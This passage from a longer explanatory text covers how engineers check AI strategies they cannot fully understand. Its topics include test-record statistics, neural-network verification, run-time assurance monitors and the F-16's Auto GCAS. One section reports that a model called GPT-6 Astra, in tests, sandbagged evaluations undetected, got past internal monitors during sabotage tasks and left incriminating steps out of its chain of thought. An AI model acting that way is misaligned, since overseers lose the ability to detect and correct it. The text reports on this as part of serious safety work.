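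Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced the connections and found that about half the cells and wires lay on a path that could lead to the output. Next, a program fixed individual cells at a constant value, tested the circuit and left each cell fixed if performance held up. Only 32 cells proved necessary, but some of them had no path to the output. Fixing one of these severely degraded the circuit, although no other cell used its output as an input. Thompson suspected these cells acted on their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

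The program's tests also missed the small harm done by holding any one of several cells in the top-left corner constant, but the damage was noticeable once the program had done this to all of them. Thompson had to intervene and watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a time. An engineer who edited this circuit from its wiring diagram would have removed cells that it needed. Even with a test after each edit, an engineer could have approved a series of edits that together damaged the circuit.

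Leela's network has no close equivalent to the hidden physical coupling, because every influence in it passes through calculations that researchers can inspect. It is more likely to share the accumulation of small effects. Jenner and colleagues expect that many heads besides the ones they identified contribute to look-ahead, so engineers who removed only the obvious ones might leave much of the strategy in place.

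Thompson's circuit was easier to retrain than to analyse. When he loaded it into another part of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7 percent, but further evolution restored perfect performance within 100 generations. Retraining it required a good test of its behaviour but no knowledge of how it worked. The circuit was still reliable only under the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked across the 10 °C temperature range present during evolution, but faltered when Thompson put a light bulb near the chip or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

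### Why a plausible explanation can be unfaithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the action. Plausible explanations are often unfaithful, because many reasons can fit the same action. As Schut and colleagues point out, AlphaZero chooses the line it estimates to have the highest value, and many concepts might account for that estimate. A commentator will naturally pick one that makes sense to people, whether or not the network uses it.

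An unfaithful explanation may do no harm when someone only needs to know whether one move is good. The bishop's detour works because it weakens Black's king, however AlphaZero arrived at it. Such an explanation becomes a problem when an operator relies on it to predict what the system will do next. Someone who believed that the Trane controller chose 47 °F to save energy might have approved the same setting for every chiller, including those with accurate sensors.

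Asking the system to explain its strategy doesn't solve the problem. A language model's account of its reasons is another output of the same trained network, and training that rewards convincing accounts doesn't necessarily make them true. Researchers have to check the account by intervening, as they did with Leela. They can change the stated cause and see whether the action changes.

### Large language models in 2026

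Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers can now read some, but far from all, of what happens inside them. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) that the lens measures the average causal effect of internal activations on the model's later outputs across many contexts. This identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it hasn't yet done so.

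Gurnee and colleagues call this set of representations the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which a small part of the brain's activity is available for report and deliberate reasoning while most processing remains automatic. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, places the J-space in a band of the model's intermediate layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model. This is useful outside support for the method, but it is far from an independent test of the whole theory.

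With the lens, an operator could find a concept that affects a model's actions but is missing from its written answer. The lens is less suited to studying the automatic processing outside the J-space, where a learned strategy might also operate. An operator would also find it difficult to recognise a strategy that people have no word for, and AlphaZero's concepts suggest that such strategies exist.

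The chess researchers list several open problems. Jenner and colleagues want a precise account of how look-ahead works and combines with simpler rules, and ask whether language models use similarly principled mechanisms. Schut and colleagues say researchers still debate which layers to examine. Their method can miss concepts that don't correspond to a single direction in the activations, and it doesn't describe the concepts it finds in words. Until these problems are solved, researchers can use interpretability to gather evidence about particular strategies but not to rule out the presence of others.

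Many operators therefore rely on the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that recent models write out before acting, because it is easier to read. People or other programs can monitor it for signs of trouble. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI credits such monitoring with helping its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, and that several of those researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring valuable but "fragile".

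OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Astra's model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

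OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In its other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The company also found no evidence of steganography (reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text), and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

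These are good reasons not to conclude that Astra routinely hides its intentions. They are weaker reasons to trust its written reasoning, because a model that can leave out incriminating steps when told to might also do so in other circumstances. An operator who reads a plan to break a rule still has a strong reason to intervene, but finding no such plan is now a weaker reason to let an unfamiliar strategy continue. OpenAI says the results underscore the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

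Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), AI safety experts were alarmed by reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more of their work before writing anything. Several worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

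## Can a strategy be verified without being understood?

An operator can check a system's behaviour without knowing why its strategy works. Testers can run the system and count its failures. Formal verification uses mathematics to check every case within stated limits.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure, and let p be its unknown chance of failing in any one trial. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally look for the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

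(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3 percent. A system that failed more often than that would have had less than one chance in twenty of passing all 1,000. If exactly one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

These bounds are weaker than a clean record suggests. Zhan and colleagues' cooling controller ran for about 2,000 hours without a safety violation. If each hour counts as a trial, the true violation rate could still be as high as one in 670 hours, or about one every four weeks. That rate may be tolerable in a data centre with staff and a backup controller.

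The standard for commercial aviation is much stricter. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

Cars have a less demanding target, but showing that they meet it would still take a great deal of driving. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years at an average of 25 miles per hour around the clock, and it would show only that they were probably no worse than human drivers.

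The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the system will face in use, and that the system does not change between trials. KataGo's years of ordinary games did not resemble the ring attack. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller retrained its networks every day, so on a strict reading its count restarted daily, and 24 hours without a failure rule out only failure rates above one every eight hours.

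Combining several less reliable programs does not spare engineers long tests, as Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Suppose two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails only when both do. If the failures are independent, they coincide about once in ten billion hours, well within aviation's target. But if one failure in a thousand affects both programs, joint failures happen once in 100 million hours, ten times too often. Engineers would need equally long tests to show that shared failures are rare enough. Assuming independence is especially risky for learned systems, since KataGo and a Go program with a quite different network turned out to have the same weakness.

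Simulation can reduce the amount of testing needed by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose an aircraft system can fail catastrophically only in close encounters, which occur once in 10,000 flight hours. One failure per billion hours then corresponds to one per 100,000 encounters, so 300,000 clean encounters would be enough, which a simulator can run. This reduction depends on failures being confined to close encounters and on the simulator matching the real aircraft. A strategy that fails in calm flight, or that exploits a sensor fault missing from the simulator, would pass the test.

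Engineers can also include what they knew before the tests by using a Bayesian prior, a starting estimate of how likely each failure rate is. One common kind of prior has the same effect as adding b clean trials to the n observed, so the bound becomes roughly 3/(b + n). With 10,000 hours of real testing, the prior would have to be equivalent to almost three billion clean hours to meet aviation's target. Decades of service can justify a fairly strong prior for a familiar part, but a new strategy has no such history.

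### Asking about every input at once

Testing checks a network on a sample of inputs, while formal verification aims to cover every input in a chosen range. Engineers give a program called a solver the network's weights, that range and a description of the outputs they want to rule out. The solver looks for an input in the range that produces a forbidden output. It may find one (a counterexample), prove that none exists, or run out of time. The solver works only with the network's arithmetic, so nobody has to know what the weights represent.

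The search is difficult because many networks use neurons called rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the rest of such a network is linear arithmetic, which solvers handle easily. But each ReLU adds a choice between two cases, so 300 of them allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

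Modern solvers skip most of these combinations by calculating bounds. For example, a solver might check whether the tiny network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) can exceed 1.5 when x is between 0 and 2. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 1, so a rough calculation allows y to reach 2, which is too loose to rule out values above 1.5. The solver then splits the range at x = 1. Below 1, ReLU(x − 1) is zero and y equals x, which is at most 1. Above 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. This proves that y never exceeds 1.5 for any x in the range, without testing individual values.

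No known verification method is fast for every network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that show why. Each is based on a puzzle about whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The designer turned each formula into a network that can produce a particular output only if such a setting exists. A method that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this kind. The puzzle is known to be NP-complete, and computer scientists have looked for such a method for decades without success.

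### The ACAS Xu networks

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a solver that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could. It saves work by splitting a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. They tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, which had 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network's five inputs describe the aircraft's situation relative to an intruder, and its five outputs score the possible advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict".

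The team wrote ten properties that the advice should satisfy. One was that a network should never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and the solver proved this for most of the networks. Another was that if the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should repeat that advice or report "clear of conflict". The solver found an input for which the network did neither.

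Checking four of these properties on all 45 networks, and the other six on one network each, means answering 186 questions. In 2017, some of these took days to answer, and some checks never finished. At the 2026 competition, according to Ladner and colleagues, three tools answered all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per question. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and showed that it failed in the other 47.

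A property can be refuted even if no aircraft would have collided, because the network may have given unusual but harmless advice or the engineers may have written the property too strictly. A counterexample is still more useful than a failure rate, because engineers can examine the exact situation and decide whether the strategy or the property is wrong.

### How large a network can be

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters (adjustable numbers) to 138 million. The results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, show that size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify.

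| Networks | Parameters | Questions settled by the winning tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The perfect score on the largest network comes from asking narrow questions. Each was whether small changes to some or all of the pixels in one photograph could make the network misclassify it. A proof for one photograph gives no information about any other photograph. The vision transformers were about two thousand times smaller, but their designers had left out the questions that a simpler method could already settle, so the remaining ones were harder.

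Language models are even harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to certify that GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, would choose the same next token (a word or part of one) after any small change to the numbers that represent the text inside the network. At one size of change, the method certified 40 percent of 50 samples. A smaller safety margin raised this to 54 percent but produced some false certificates. The larger margin produced none on 150 samples from two models. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of false certificates could still be as high as 2 percent of samples, so these certificates depend partly on testing.

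Solvers themselves have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The winner did so once, and one newcomer did so 955 times, mostly because of a late programming error. In the vision-transformer test, a tool that finished tenth overall claimed to have proved all 200 properties, compared with the winner's 123. The test can't show whether this was a breakthrough or a mistake, because its designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples. The overall runner-up, which two researchers created over two months with Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, gave no wrong answers in the main track.

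This is a reason for caution about any "proof" that consists only of a solver's verdict. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is for solvers to also output the proof itself, which a much simpler program could then check. Rounding is another source of error. Many solvers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, so its results can differ from the solver's in cases very close to a boundary.

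### Harm that the specification never mentions

A correct proof covers only what engineers wrote in the specification. Hobbs and colleagues separate verification ("Did we build the system right?") from validation ("Did we build the right system?"). A solver can help with verification, but people still have to supply the requirements.

The gap matters most for emergent strategies, because a specification lists only the harms its writers thought of. A proof that OpenAI's racing boat always obeyed the game's controls would not have stopped it from circling in the lagoon. KataGo plays only legal moves even when it loses its ring of stones. At the Trane site, a proof that the master sensor never read above 45 °F would have held even with a faulty sensor and water that was too warm.

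People can add a property to verify after each surprise, as Wang and colleagues did when they stopped KataGo from passing too early, but the next attacker found a different flaw. Verification protects best where engineers can describe the harm directly, whatever strategy might cause it. "The water never exceeds 45 °F" rules out many bad strategies at once, as long as it refers to the water itself and not just a sensor reading. Nobody has a comparably short description of a fair market price or a good position in Go.

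Components that pass verification separately can also fail when they operate together. Suppose two cooling controllers share a pump that delivers 100 litres of water a minute. Engineers prove that each controller keeps its room cool as long as it can draw up to 60 litres a minute. On a hot day both need 60, the pump can't supply 120, and the rooms overheat. Both proofs are correct, but they rely on an assumption that is false when both controllers need that much water at once. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs are a subtler case. Each program could provably stay within its permitted prices and never send its rival a message, and the pair would still keep prices high.

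Engineers write contracts that state what each component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. They then have to check that the guarantees of some components satisfy the assumptions of others. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that current ways of checking learning systems give too little support for guarantees about the whole system. Information passes from sensors to learned perception, then to planning and physical action, and some of it can be lost at each step. The paper therefore concludes that proofs about a single model are useful in practice only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the system that contains it.

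Proofs that cover a controller together with its surroundings exist, but for small problems. The control tasks in the competition have between two and six state variables, such as positions and speeds. For each task, the solver must determine whether the system stays within its limits from every state that the certificate marks as safe. Of the 12 claims to be checked, six were true and six false. The designers had to build a description of the physics into the network before a solver could start.

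### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this approach to much more capable systems by combining three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a certain harm is below one in a million.

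The proposal is appealing because people would not have to understand the AI's strategy, only the world model, the specification and the program that checks the proof, all of which they could design to be readable. The proof could also cover something smaller than the AI itself, since a huge model might write a plan or a compact controller and the verifier would examine only that. AI systems could help build the world model and find the proofs, because a bad proof would fail the check whoever wrote it.

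Critics doubt that anyone can supply the inputs that verification needs. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that people lack the models and data to describe most serious threats accurately enough. The engineering literature supports part of this. Hobbs and colleagues warn that real systems generally deviate from their models, and that a significant deviation invalidates the guarantee. Their remedy is a model that allows for a range of behaviour. A wider range makes the guarantee more trustworthy but leaves fewer actions that a verifier can approve.

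Supporters can reply that every safety argument relies on some model of the world, and that writing the model down lets others find its mistakes. This is a good reply for a cooling plant or an aircraft, where engineers already have tested equations and know which quantities matter. It is much weaker for an AI that advises millions of people, because nobody knows how to write "causes no serious harm" as a formula. Zheng and colleagues also report severe problems of scale and specification in verifying large general-purpose models directly. They would instead use such models as assistants whose outputs other components check.

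An AI searching for the highest-scoring plan that passes the verifier may choose one that relies on a mistake in the world model, much as the boat learned to exploit the flaw in its reward. A proof can't detect this mistake because it assumes the world model is correct. The guarantee is therefore most convincing when the world model has been tested against reality in the conditions the plan would create.

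### How aviation treats learned components

Such proofs are not yet available for most networks, but aviation authorities have still had to decide what evidence to accept. Conventional aircraft software must meet written requirements. For the most critical functions, developers trace each piece of code back to a requirement, which helps show that the program contains nothing unintended. They cannot trace the individual weights in a network to requirements this way.

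The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with what it calls learning assurance, in which developers justify the data, the training process and the tests of the finished model, as well as the code. Its 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. The 2024 roadmap for AI safety from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in service. The distinction matters because each change to a network can invalidate earlier tests and proofs.

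SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, were still developing a joint process for certifying learned components in 2026, according to Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) in *GURU*. They find that the EASA and FAA documents and the draft standard agree on a basic arrangement, in which an independent monitor checks the learned component against fixed limits and a person supervises. Grosvenor and colleagues work for a company whose product follows the same arrangement, so they have an interest in finding agreement, but they acknowledge that these documents differ in status and don't form a single certification regime.

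Formal verification can already contribute to this kind of evidence. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment manufacturer, supplied the competition with three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. The properties to be checked include whether the estimate stays within a given range under given conditions, and whether it moves no more than a set amount when sensor readings change slightly. Seven tools settled all 62 questions, proving 45 and refuting 17. The company calls checks of a network's correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that it has no unintended functions, though the proofs can rule out only the functions that the company's engineers thought to exclude.

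The FAA was cautious in its first use of AI. Grosvenor and colleagues report that in September 2026 the agency introduced an airspace management system that supplements existing ones, while human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. For learned components with more direct control, engineers increasingly rely on run-time assurance, in which a monitor and a trusted backup keep the system safe even if nobody has verified the network.

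## How do engineers override a controller they cannot verify?

Run-time assurance leaves the learned controller as it is and puts a small, trusted device between it and the machinery. Engineers verify the device instead of the controller. In their tutorial on the method, Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the controller changes. That would suit a system like Luo and colleagues' cooling controller, which retrained its networks every day.

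### How a command reaches the machinery

One common design is the Simplex architecture. In each cycle, the learned controller reads the state of the system and proposes a command, while a backup controller computes a safe one. A monitor predicts the state that the learned controller's command would lead to. If the backup could still keep the system out of danger from that state, decision logic sends the learned controller's command to the machinery. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command.

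The argument for safety goes one cycle at a time. Suppose the system starts in a state that the backup can handle. If the decision logic accepts the learned controller's command, the backup can also handle the next state, because the monitor has just checked that it can. If the decision logic sends the backup's command instead, the backup can still handle the next state, because engineers designed it to keep the system in such states. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle. It doesn't depend on how the learned controller chose its command, so the controller could be a neural network, a person or a random-number generator.

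Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, checked this reasoning with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. They treated the learned controller as a black box and assumed, realistically, that the monitor takes readings at intervals instead of continuously. To apply the result to a particular aircraft, engineers must still show that it starts in a safe state and that the learned controller cannot cause harm between two checks. They must also show that whenever a check fails, the aircraft is in a state from which the backup can take over and keep it safe for as long as the backup runs.

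### Why the safe set is smaller than it looks

A monitor that steps in only after a safety rule is broken usually acts too late. If aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, for example, one that is 31 metres from another and closing fast has not yet broken the rule, but it may no longer be able to avoid breaking it.

Engineers therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state in which nothing has yet gone wrong, from the safe set. The safe set contains only the states from which some available action can still keep the system out of danger indefinitely.

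A car driving straight at a wall shows the difference. Suppose it is 8 metres away and can brake at 1 m/s². A car with speed v and braking a needs v²/2a metres to stop, so it can stop within a distance d only if

v ≤ √(2ad) = √(2 × 1 × 8) = 4 m/s.

At 5 m/s, the car needs 12.5 metres to stop. Even if it brakes immediately and fully, it will hit the wall two seconds later at 3 m/s. No controller can prevent the collision, even though the car has not hit anything yet. The limit of 4 m/s applies whatever the learned controller was going to do next, including braking.

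The limit depends on the backup. A backup that uses only half the available braking can guarantee safety only up to √(2 × 0.5 × 8) ≈ 2.8 m/s, although the car could stop from 4 m/s with full braking.

The speed at which the backup has to start braking also depends on how often the monitor checks. Suppose the car can also accelerate at 1 m/s². The backup then has to start braking at about 3.8 m/s with ten checks a second, but at about 2.2 m/s with only one, because the car could get faster and closer before the next check. Slagel and colleagues found, while proving that one drone could follow another safely, that the proof worked only if the time between checks stayed below a certain limit.

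A single formula, h = 2ad − v², describes the safe set for the car, which is safe as long as h is at least zero. Engineers call such a formula a barrier function. Finding one can be very hard for a system with many variables. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

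Engineers can avoid the formula by simulating the backup while the system runs. Before accepting a command, the monitor computes the path the system would follow if the backup took over immediately afterwards. The path must avoid danger until it reaches a state that engineers already know is safe. For a car, that state can be standing still. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its path might end in a circle it can repeat, and a spacecraft's in a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these predictions may become less accurate as the simulated path gets longer.

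### Switching to the backup or correcting the command

The decision logic in a Simplex system chooses between two commands and nothing in between. A safety filter instead changes the learned controller's command as little as possible to keep the system in the safe set. At each moment, it solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_des‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −kh.

u_des is the learned controller's command, u is the command sent to the machinery, which must be able to carry it out, and k is a positive number that engineers choose. The inequality, called the barrier condition, limits how fast h can fall. The limit tightens as h approaches zero, and at zero h can't fall at all. If the condition always holds, h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−kt), so h never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above. Hobbs and colleagues generalize the condition by allowing any steadily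 increasing function of h that equals zero at h = 0 to replace kh.

For the car, the distance d shrinks at the rate v and the speed v grows at the rate u. With a = 1, this gives dh/dt = −2v − 2vu, and the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ k(2d − v²)/(2v) − 1.

Suppose the learned controller commands full acceleration when the car is 8 metres from the wall. If k is 1 and the Simplex monitor checks ten times a second, the two devices send the following commands, where negative numbers mean braking.

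| Speed (m/s) | h | Command under Simplex (m/s²) | Command from the filter (m/s²) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 3.5 | 3.75 | 1 | −0.46 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Simplex leaves the learned controller alone for longer and then intervenes abruptly, while the filter starts earlier and increases its correction gradually. Engineers can change how early the filter starts by adjusting k. If k were 2, the filter would still allow full acceleration at 3 m/s, but it would have to correct more sharply later. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated a car like this one, both methods kept it within similar limits, and the filter was slightly more cautious.

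Abrupt switching can wear out machinery, interrupt its operation and jolt passengers. A filter avoids this, but it generally needs more computing power, and engineers have to know how each command affects h.

The Robotarium is a robotics laboratory that people use over the internet, submitting their own programs to control a group of small robots. Checking every program in advance would take the staff too long, so the laboratory treats each one as a black box and filters its commands. The filter uses barrier conditions to prevent collisions while keeping the robots' movements as close as possible to what the program commanded.

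Both methods allow a strange command if it is safe. A car that had learned to approach walls fast and brake late could keep doing so, provided it could always stop in time. A professional Go player with a veto over AlphaGo's moves would have had to judge how good each move was, which is much harder than checking whether a car can still stop.

### Giving control back

Once a Simplex backup has taken over, the decision logic needs a rule for returning control. In an unlatched system, the learned controller regains control as soon as the warning condition ends. For example, the backup might act only while h is at or below a small positive threshold ε. (In one worked example, Hobbs and colleagues reverse this inequality, which would put the backup in charge far from danger and remove it close to danger.) If the learned controller keeps commanding acceleration, an unlatched system may alternate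 rapidly between full throttle and full braking.

A latched system keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met. The backup may have to run for a fixed time or bring the system to a particular state, or a person may have to approve the return to the original controller, as after a manual shutdown in the Trane trials.

Slagel and colleagues proved that automatically returning control to the learned controller is safe if the monitor would accept every state that meets the release condition. In one of their examples, a drone meets another aircraft head-on. The backup moves the drone sideways without reducing its forward speed. The learned controller takes over again once the other aircraft is a set distance behind.

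How soon control should return to the original controller depends on what the backup can do. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which only get a system out of danger, from reversionary controllers, which can also finish the job, though often less well. Luo and colleagues' rule-based program was reversionary. A backup that can only brake must return control so that the car can complete its trip.

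### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter shows how these choices work in practice. The unverified controller here is a human pilot.

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or unconscious. DefenceTalk reports 34 such crashes among US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 percent of all F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind. Engineers first tried to prevent them with warnings. Air Force Magazine reports that the F-16 acquired six different warning systems without any change in its accident rate. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond, and conscious ones often ignored the warnings or switched them off because they seemed to come too early.

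Auto GCAS, which the Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014, works by simulating its backup, an automatic recovery manoeuvre. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the system locates the aircraft on the map, finds the highest ground ahead and continually calculates the path the recovery would follow. If that path would come within a safety margin of the ground, the system takes over. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at five g, or five times the force of gravity, then returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

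The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order, with collision prevention last, was critical to the system's acceptance.

To do no harm, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when equipment it depends on has failed. The pilot must also be able to interrupt any recovery. To avoid interfering, the system must stay inactive during landings. The pilot can choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying, or turn the system off.

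The designers also needed to know how late an automatic recovery had to begin to avoid interfering with the pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The researchers measured the "time available", meaning the time left before it would be too late to avoid the ground, and chose 1.5 seconds as the criterion. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a later automatic recovery wouldn't interfere. According to Air Force Magazine, the designers set Auto GCAS to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left, when a computer can still react in time but a person can't.

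The system acts late, so pilots can fly manoeuvres that look reckless, such as diving to fire at a target on the ground. This leaves little margin for error, but acting earlier might have made the system useless. During its development, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues also report that having an off switch helped pilots to trust the system.

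In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning at nearly nine g and more than 400 knots. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic cockpit voice called "altitude" and then "pull up". His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him over the radio three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes this as the fourth confirmed save.

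Later counts differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest F-16 count, 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also gives 12 F-16s and adds three F-22s, which have a simpler version that acts at a preset altitude instead of using a map.

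Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious, as in two 2020 rescues over Nevada that Popular Science describes, but harder when the pilot was also pulling up, as the first pilot on the list was. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of the deaths from such crashes is the developer's own estimate. Still, a dozen or so rescues are much better evidence for Auto GCAS than there ever was for the six warning systems. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin fitting it to two of its aircraft types.

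### What the guarantee depends on

As with formal verification, the guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the system. If the car's brakes deliver 0.8 m/s² instead of 1, a car that starts braking at 4 m/s from 8 metres away will hit the wall at 1.8 m/s. Engineers can plan for the weakest braking they think possible. If that is 0.8 m/s², the speed limit at 8 metres drops to about 3.6 m/s. They can also add disturbances such as wind to the equations and require the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within stated bounds.

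Faulty sensors can cause the same kind of failure. If the sensor reads 8 metres when the wall is 7 metres away, a car that starts braking at 4 m/s will hit the wall at 1.4 m/s. In an F-16, a navigation fault could cause an automatic recovery to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the equipment it relies on and does not start a recovery if it finds a fault. This prevents a faulty recovery from causing a crash, but leaves the pilot without protection.

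Engineers also have to describe the danger in terms that a monitor can measure. Auto GCAS protects against crashes into terrain, but its pull-up could cause a collision with another aircraft. The Air Force developed a separate system for mid-air collisions, which chooses among nine manoeuvres. It then had to combine the two systems so that neither would avoid one crash by causing another.

Hobbs and colleagues describe ASTM F3269 as the first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft from the standards organisation ASTM. It covers designs with several backups for different dangers, and these backups sometimes conflict. For example, a drone that is about to hit the ground and also leave its permitted airspace may not be able to avoid both. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so it avoids the ground and accepts that the drone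 may cross the boundary.

The backup must work in time. Adhikary and Dey object that existing design methods guarantee that a system will recover eventually but not by a deadline, and that the guarantee often covers only a small range of starting states. They propose a method that takes the deadline as an input.

The backup can even be a neural network if the monitor simulates and checks each recovery path before relying on it. If the network fails to find a new safe path, the system can follow the last one that passed the check.

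That moves the burden to the monitor, and Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" Adding a second monitor would raise the same question. Supporters of Simplex answer by keeping the switching logic and backup manoeuvres simple enough to verify thoroughly.

Run-time assurance also adds cost, parts that can fail and new targets for hackers. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using it where a simple controller would be enough or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. They also don't regard it as a substitute for some confidence in the controller it supervises.

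### Software agents without equations of motion

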